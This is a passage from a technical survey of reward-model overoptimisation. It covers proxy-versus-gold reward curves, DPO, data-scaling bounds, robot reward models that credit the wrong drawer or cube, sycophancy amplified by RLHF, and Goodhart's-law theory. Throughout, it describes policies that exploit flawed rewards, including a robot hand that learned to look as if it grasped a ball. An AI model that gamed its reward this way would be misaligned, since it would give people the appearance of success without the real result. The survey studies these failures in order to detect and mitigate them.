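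Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were versions of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

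In their reinforcement learning runs, adding the usual KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so stopping training early would have worked as well. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each update, and they do not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

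### Ten nats are not always the same amount of optimisation

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that when a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy earned the same average reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

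Best-of-n only picks among responses that the reference policy already gives, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the policy, and some of those changes may be unrelated to the reward. For example, replacing "large" with "big" in every answer would increase the policy's KL divergence without making the answers better or worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

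*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms the difference by calculating the maximum reward gain that any method could achieve at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this maximum. PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested. Capping KL divergence at 10 nats therefore restricts reinforcement learning much more than best-of-n.

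The gold score also rises and then falls with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains the policy on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72% while the gap widened from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In both cases the gold score came from a different benchmark than the training questions, so some of the gap reflects the change of task.

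### Direct alignment: the same problem without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is slow and complicated. Direct alignment algorithms skip both steps and train the policy on the preference data itself. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under KL-regularised optimisation. Solving that formula for the reward of a response y gives

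r(y) = β × log(policy probability of y / reference probability of y) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss and leaves only probabilities:

−log σ(β × log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β × log(π(l)/π₀(l))),

where w is the preferred response, l is the other one, π is the policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model.

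Suppose the reference policy gives both responses a probability of 1%, and training raises the preferred one to 2% and lowers the other to 0.5%. With β = 0.1, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so the model predicts that people will choose the preferred response 53% of the time. For the prediction to be 73%, the difference would have to be 1, and the policy would have to make the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A small β therefore both permits and requires very large departures from the reference policy.

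In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO leads to overoptimisation even though it doesn't query a separate proxy. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β. They also tested SLiC, whose loss is zero once the difference in reward reaches a fixed margin, and IPO, whose loss penalises differences on either side of that margin. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

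For all three algorithms, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. The largest overoptimised less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later reported similar results on the same task. Under a weak constraint, nearly all the existing methods it tested peaked after 30–40% of the data.

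The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas is better. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points.

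#### Why the loss permits bad policies

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each wins once. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.05% each and the other 99.9% to C, which appears in neither comparison.

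An ordinary reward model has the same gap, since comparing A with B does not reveal the score of C. But developers can inspect the reward model's score for C, or collect a label for C, before training a policy, whereas in direct alignment any error about C is already in the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training actually reaches such solutions. They built a small decision tree in which they could calculate the probability of every path, and trained a network on one comparison between two paths. All three algorithms moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and the probability of the two compared paths often shrank. The results varied a lot between runs, as expected when many policies minimise the same loss.

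They also checked whether developers could detect over-optimisation from training statistics. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs had no discernible relationship with the win rate. This agrees with the previous section's finding that accuracy alone is a poor guide to policy quality.

### How far can a given amount of data take a policy?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allowed more optimisation but did not find a clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, they argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

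√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. Allowing more KL divergence does not help once K exceeds roughly log M, and adding data does not help if K is too small.

Their mathematical model is a simple one. There is a large pool of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowing the rewards, while the trained policy can use the M comparisons. The theorem states that

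gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

#### The limit from KL divergence

The proof establishes the two limits separately. For KL divergence, it uses a general inequality, which holds for any quantity f:

(average of f under the new policy) ≤ K + log(average of exp f under the reference policy).

Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the overall average, where t is any positive number. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so its rewards are normally distributed and the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

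gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K). This bound has the same square-root shape as the early part of the best-of-n curve, where the gold reward is roughly a × d.

#### The limit from data

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can therefore choose the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, or an average response if those are all bad. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt.

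The highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. To bound it, let Z be the gain from the best available choice. The exponential of tZ is one of the exponentials for the individual choices, so it cannot exceed their sum, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither argument depends on how the proxy is trained, and both also cover noisy labels.

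For example, suppose σ = 1 and p = 1%. With 600 comparisons, the gain can be at most 2.3, and a KL divergence above 2.6 nats does not raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit slightly less than doubles to 4.2, and a KL divergence above 8.7 nats does not raise it further.

#### Can a policy reach the limit?

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the upper limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses completely. The policy then draws a random group, whose size is limited by K, from the ranked responses that suit the prompt, and picks the best. If labels are noisy, the policy ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they won, and the loss from wrong rankings vanishes as the number of responses grows. For a fixed p and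 large budgets, the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

They conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as much data would justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. But p is hard to determine. In the theoretical model, comparisons help with a new prompt only if the same responses suit it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses nobody has compared, and p has to represent that ability. The theorem therefore suggests how K should change with M, but it doesn't give a value for K.

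The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gold reward and does not predict a decline. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that use their data less well than this ideal one.

#### The experiment

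To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

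They repeated the test with tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses by the exponential formula for the optimal KL-regularised policy. In some runs they also used the Bradley–Terry model to add label noise, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives each formula's R², the share of variation in peak gold reward it explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
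|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. The log M formula fits almost as well in several settings, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Significance tests did not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest proxy in any setting, but they did favour √(log M) for the larger proxies with exact labels.

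The two fits are hard to tell apart because their curves are nearly the same over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. Each fit also has two free constants that can absorb the difference. Even at 300 million comparisons, their predicted gains over the 600-comparison proxy would differ by only about 14%. The choice between them hardly matters for planning, since both imply that each tenfold increase in data gives a modest improvement.

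The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude from the fits. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, so larger datasets were also more varied, and 300 more comparisons on an existing prompt might help less than 300 on a new one. The gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, so the formula fits in a case that its proof does not cover. The researchers also did not train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

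### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model gives every response one fixed score, so its preferences are consistent and cannot form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry noise that Aouad and colleagues added makes the labels less reliable, but on average they still reflect the same scores, whereas people may disagree because they want different things.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) shows that the choice of annotator can change the conclusion of an experiment. It compares policies trained on choices made by people, by a single GPT-4 prompt, and by a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each kind of annotator then judged the policies trained on its own labels. The policies trained and judged by people or by the noisy pool improved and then got worse. Those trained and judged by the single GPT-4 prompt kept improving, and best-of-n with n = 1,024 looked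 much better than PPO. People, however, preferred the PPO policy, which beat a reference model in 55% of comparisons, compared with 51% for best-of-n.

The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), so a check of its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Its labels were more consistent than people's, however. A single human label differed from the majority of other labels 35% of the time, compared with 10% for a GPT-4 label. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner under optimisation. But Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with noise-free labels, so consistent labels do not guarantee safety. An amount of optimisation that is safe against a gold model may be too much against a proxy trained on people's choices.

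The gold model can also be wrong in ways that these experiments would not reveal, because they use its scores as the standard. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34, an obvious case of overoptimisation. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for "A sponge".

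Human judges can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because people chose the clips in which it appeared to succeed. A gold model in place of those people would measure how well the proxy had learned their choices, but not whether the hand had grasped the ball.

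## Control experiments that train a policy against a fixed learned reward

A simulator records the position of every object, so researchers can check whether a robot grasped a ball or only appeared to. In most of the experiments below, they trained a policy on a fixed learned reward, so nobody corrected the reward's errors as the policy exploited them.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

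A policy that learns together with its reward model can behave well even if the reward is flawed, because the reward only has to improve on the policy's current behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this on nine games by freezing the reward model from the most successful run and training a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their rewards. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the game score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed. Such loopholes did not last when labelling continued during training, because new comparisons penalised the behaviour once it became common.

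McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for conditions that make these failures worse. They use "sampler" for the policy trained alongside the reward, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and "relearner" for the new policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they kept the number of synthetic comparisons at 2,000, collected over 50 rounds, and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer improved its performance but made the relearners worse.

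McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler trained for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two good clips. Few of them show how mediocre running differs from bad running, which a new policy needs to learn first. The Pong experiment described earlier had the opposite imbalance, because all its labels came from the start of training. The explanation for HalfCheetah is a hypothesis based on inspecting example datasets, and longer training did not have the same effect in a small grid world.

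A second grid world, with an inside and an outside room joined by a narrow gap, shows the problem more directly. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers mostly did so, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and the reward network sometimes gave very high scores there. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well either way, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

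Some learned rewards pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to learn a correction to an existing reward, and reports that the corrected rewards could generally train new policies. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used to learn the correction.

### Accurate rewards that train failing policies

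When a reward fails far from anything people compared, missing data is an obvious possible cause. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave their reward models all the information needed to work out the true reward, along with 52,326 error-free comparisons of behaviour ranging from random to expert. They then trained policies on the learned and true rewards, with three runs for each.

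| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones. In the reaching task, the failing policies averaged 45.0 and the successful ones 3.4. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward as intended, and the policies failed because that reward was wrong.

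Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on something that accompanies success in the data without causing it. In the reaching task, fast joint movements were slightly more common in high-reward states, so the policy folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. If x is the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and 0 at the mouth, the true reward includes −|x| because it penalises distance. In front of the mouth, x and −|x| are equal, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached from there. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 but x is +10, so a reward model that relied on x would favour moving the spoon too far.

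Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and it succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. The reward model therefore needs whatever information people base their judgements on, even if the policy can manage without it.

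More data helped much more on some tasks than on others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, larger datasets mostly corrected the learned reward. Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds, but performance remained poor, although continued labelling worked for Ibarz and colleagues on Atari. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding people's stated reasons to their preferences significantly reduced causal confusion.

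### Opening the right drawer and the wrong one

The failures in those experiments would have shown up in the success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that can grow while the success rate also rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

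Luo and colleagues took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts. The reward was the probability of success estimated from eight camera frames by Robometer, the general-purpose robot reward model described earlier. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

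They also tested RoboReward-8B, which Lee and Wagenmaker (2026, *RoboReward*) had trained on recordings of real robots. Another test used the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards predicted progress, penalises each step and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Finally, they ran some of the trained policies on a physical arm facing a full-size copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward and for the starting policy.

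| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Robot: success | Robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Robometer's published recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | – | – |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Both increased in all five runs. Training on the simulator's measure instead raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error. Everything else was the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

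On the physical robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's measure (95% interval 4 to 25). The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% is less certain, because its interval includes zero.

Liang and colleagues had criticised RoboReward for rewarding a robot that picked up the wrong object, and Robometer has a similar weakness. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer", the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and fell only from 0.62 to 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to about 0.01. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the kind of action but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models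 on examples in which the robot does the same thing to another object in the same scene.

### How an AUROC of 0.85 hides the error

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.85, which looks good.

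The 424 failures among these attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress. A randomly chosen failure is therefore a wrong-object failure with probability λ = 72/424, or 17%, and the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

= 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

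Robometer was barely better than chance at separating successes from wrong-object failures, but those failures had little weight in the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every one of those failures above every success.

### Why both outcomes grew

The earlier formula for the best policy under KL-regularised optimisation, which weights each attempt by exp(r/β), explains why success rose as well. For an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, this gives

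new share of c = old share of c × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts).

When optimisation is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of c then changes by a factor of about

1 + (average reward of c − average reward of all attempts)/β,

so an outcome grows if its average reward is above the overall average. It does not have to outscore success.

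Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome and β were 0.5, the formula would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The other failures, which achieve little, would fall from 69% to 47%.

Luo and colleagues did the calculation with the individual scores and chose β to match the increase in reward from training. The formula predicted gains of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured gains over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The second prediction may have been too low because the formula can only reweight attempts that the starting policy already makes, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

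Training from a different policy produced the same shift, measured by comparing each attempt before and after. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, such agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The change is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, divided by β, where p is the original share of agreeing responses. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs therefore changes little at first. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages.

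### When true success also falls

In the gold-reward experiments of the previous section, the true score rose, peaked and fell, so someone who tracked it could have stopped at the peak. But in the drawer experiment's runs from the second starting policy, success and wrong-object failures both rose at each of the four checkpoints, so stopping earlier would have meant fewer of these failures but also fewer successes.

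Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on what the gold reward measures. If it measures only successes, the policy was still improving. If it penalises opening the wrong drawer as much as it rewards opening the right one, the 10.2-point gain and 10.9-point loss roughly cancel, while training on the simulator's measure gives a net gain of about 12 points.

The classic decline can occur on the same task. In another version of the experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy network and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed patterns of random noise for the network to turn into movements. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. The same formula explains this. As β shrinks, exp(r/β) gives increasing weight to the highest scores, which in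 this case went to wrong-object failures. Once few low-scoring attempts remain, wrong-object failures can increase further only by replacing successes.

### Predicting the result before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check to run before training. They collect 120 to 512 attempts in a single run of the policy, label the outcomes, score the attempts, and compare the average reward for wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with.

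A stacking task shows why the choice of competitors matters. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that decoy stacks would increase only when a near-red decoy was in the second position.

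In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. They fell from 18% to 0% when the two cubes were swapped, and also in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys. Success in the last two arrangements reached 88% and 84%. Training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks in all three.

Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have given the wrong prediction for the swapped cubes. Decoy stacks from the first position scored 0.52 on average, above the overall average of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. So whoever runs the check has to understand how the policy trades one outcome for another and know in advance which error to look for. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, in seven of them before training, and it was correct every time, but the studies covered only two tasks.

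### Putting the other objects back

To fix the reward, Luo and colleagues removed the credit for moving an object that the instruction did not name. After each simulated attempt, they returned the simulator to each of the eight frames, put the unnamed objects back where they had started, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images showed the arm in the same place but the drawer unmoved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the score for successes stayed at 0.61.

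Training on the re-rendered images raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points, about as much as training on the simulator's own measure. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

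A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule gave no reward for nearly all such successes, and successes fell to 25 out of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, so the physical robot could only run policies trained in simulation. It also hides side effects instead of discouraging them. The share of all attempts that pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm still rose by 4.7 points, much as it did with the simulator's measure. The method would not correct a reward that scores too highly when the robot mishandles the named object, such as by spilling a cup it picks up. It could also mislead in tasks where the robot must move something the instruction does not mention,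 such as an obstacle in front of the drawer.

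## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect reward

The gold reward fell in some of the experiments described so far and kept rising in others. Those results hold for particular reward models and do not establish which kinds of error make a decline possible. Theorists study this question by making assumptions about the error and deriving the consequences for a policy that optimises the proxy.

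### Errors that are only noise

In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that a response with proxy score u then has an expected gold score of

m + (u − m − e) × V / (V + N),

where m is the average gold score, e is the average noise, and V and N are the variances of the gold score and the noise. If both averages are 0 and the variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 implies a gold score of 2. This follows from symmetry, since the gold score and the noise have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the 4 on average. If the noise had three times the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score would be 1.

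The expected gold score is below 4, but picking the highest proxy score is still the right choice. The formula is an upward-sloping straight line, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. If the expected gold score falls as the proxy score rises, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models. The regressional form comes from noise in the proxy, which here is the reward model. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. In the causal form, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it.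 For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the adversarial form, the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues link the first two forms to their reinforcement learning curve, d × (a − b log d). Noise lowers a, while extremal errors are mostly responsible for b. The distinction matters if developers refit the reward model during training. Suppose they do so in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

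k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d × (a − b log d + b log k).

Refitting adds b × d × log k but does not reduce the losses from noise. The formula also implies that ten rounds could reach a peak ten times as high as that of one round, which cannot hold indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A proxy would be safe to optimise if it never ranked the worse of two policies higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a gold reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as an opposite order.

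In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 under the gold reward and 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, and neither reward gives every policy the same value, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does.

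The proof is short if a policy can choose between two plans at random before it starts:

1. Suppose the pair is unhackable. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and run the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this mixture covers every value between worst and best.
2. Any other policy therefore ties with the mixture at some λ under the gold reward, and at some λ under the proxy.
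3. If those were 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture at λ = 0.5 would be worse than the policy under the gold reward but better under the proxy. The pair would then be hackable.
4. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise separately at each step. It also holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the gold reward always exists, though it may not be useful in practice.

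Almost every learned reward is hackable under this definition, so the definition can't separate good proxies from bad ones. It also counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward over policies that optimisation is unlikely to reach, which matter little in practice. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue one.

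### A geometric explanation of the decline

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study how a policy changes as it is optimised. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by their rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return rises fastest. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides, because they cannot be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works.

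Optimisation first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the gold reward's, the gold reward rises too. When the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and this new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the gold reward.

For example, suppose a chatbot can vary useful content, x, from 0 to 1 and padding, y, from 0 to 2. The proxy is x + y and the gold reward is x − 0.5y, so their directions are 72 degrees apart. Starting from zero, optimisation raises x and y equally until x reaches 1, where the proxy is 2 and the gold reward is 0.5. After that, only padding can increase, and as y goes from 1 to 2, the proxy rises to 3 and the gold reward falls back to 0.

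This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the policy has to turn more than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's direction. Until then, the policy moves within 90 degrees of the gold reward's direction, so the gold reward cannot fall. In the example, the limit is 18 degrees and the side forces a turn of 45 degrees, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

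The rule is cautious because it has to prevent a decline for every gold reward within the angle. If the gold reward were x + 0.5y, stopping at the same point would give 1.5 instead of the possible 2. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With it, the gold reward never fell, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. The 19.3% figure applies to those random rewards and is not an estimate of how often learned rewards fail. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may not prevent the decline.

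### Rare but very large errors

Even noise that is unrelated to quality can make the expected gold score fall as the proxy score rises, if the noise is occasionally very large. Suppose gold scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact for 999 responses in 1,000 but overrates the rest by 10. A response with a proxy score of 3 almost certainly has a gold score of 3, because an overrated response would score 3 only if its gold score were −7. But a response with a proxy score of 10 is almost certainly overrated, so its expected gold score is about 0.

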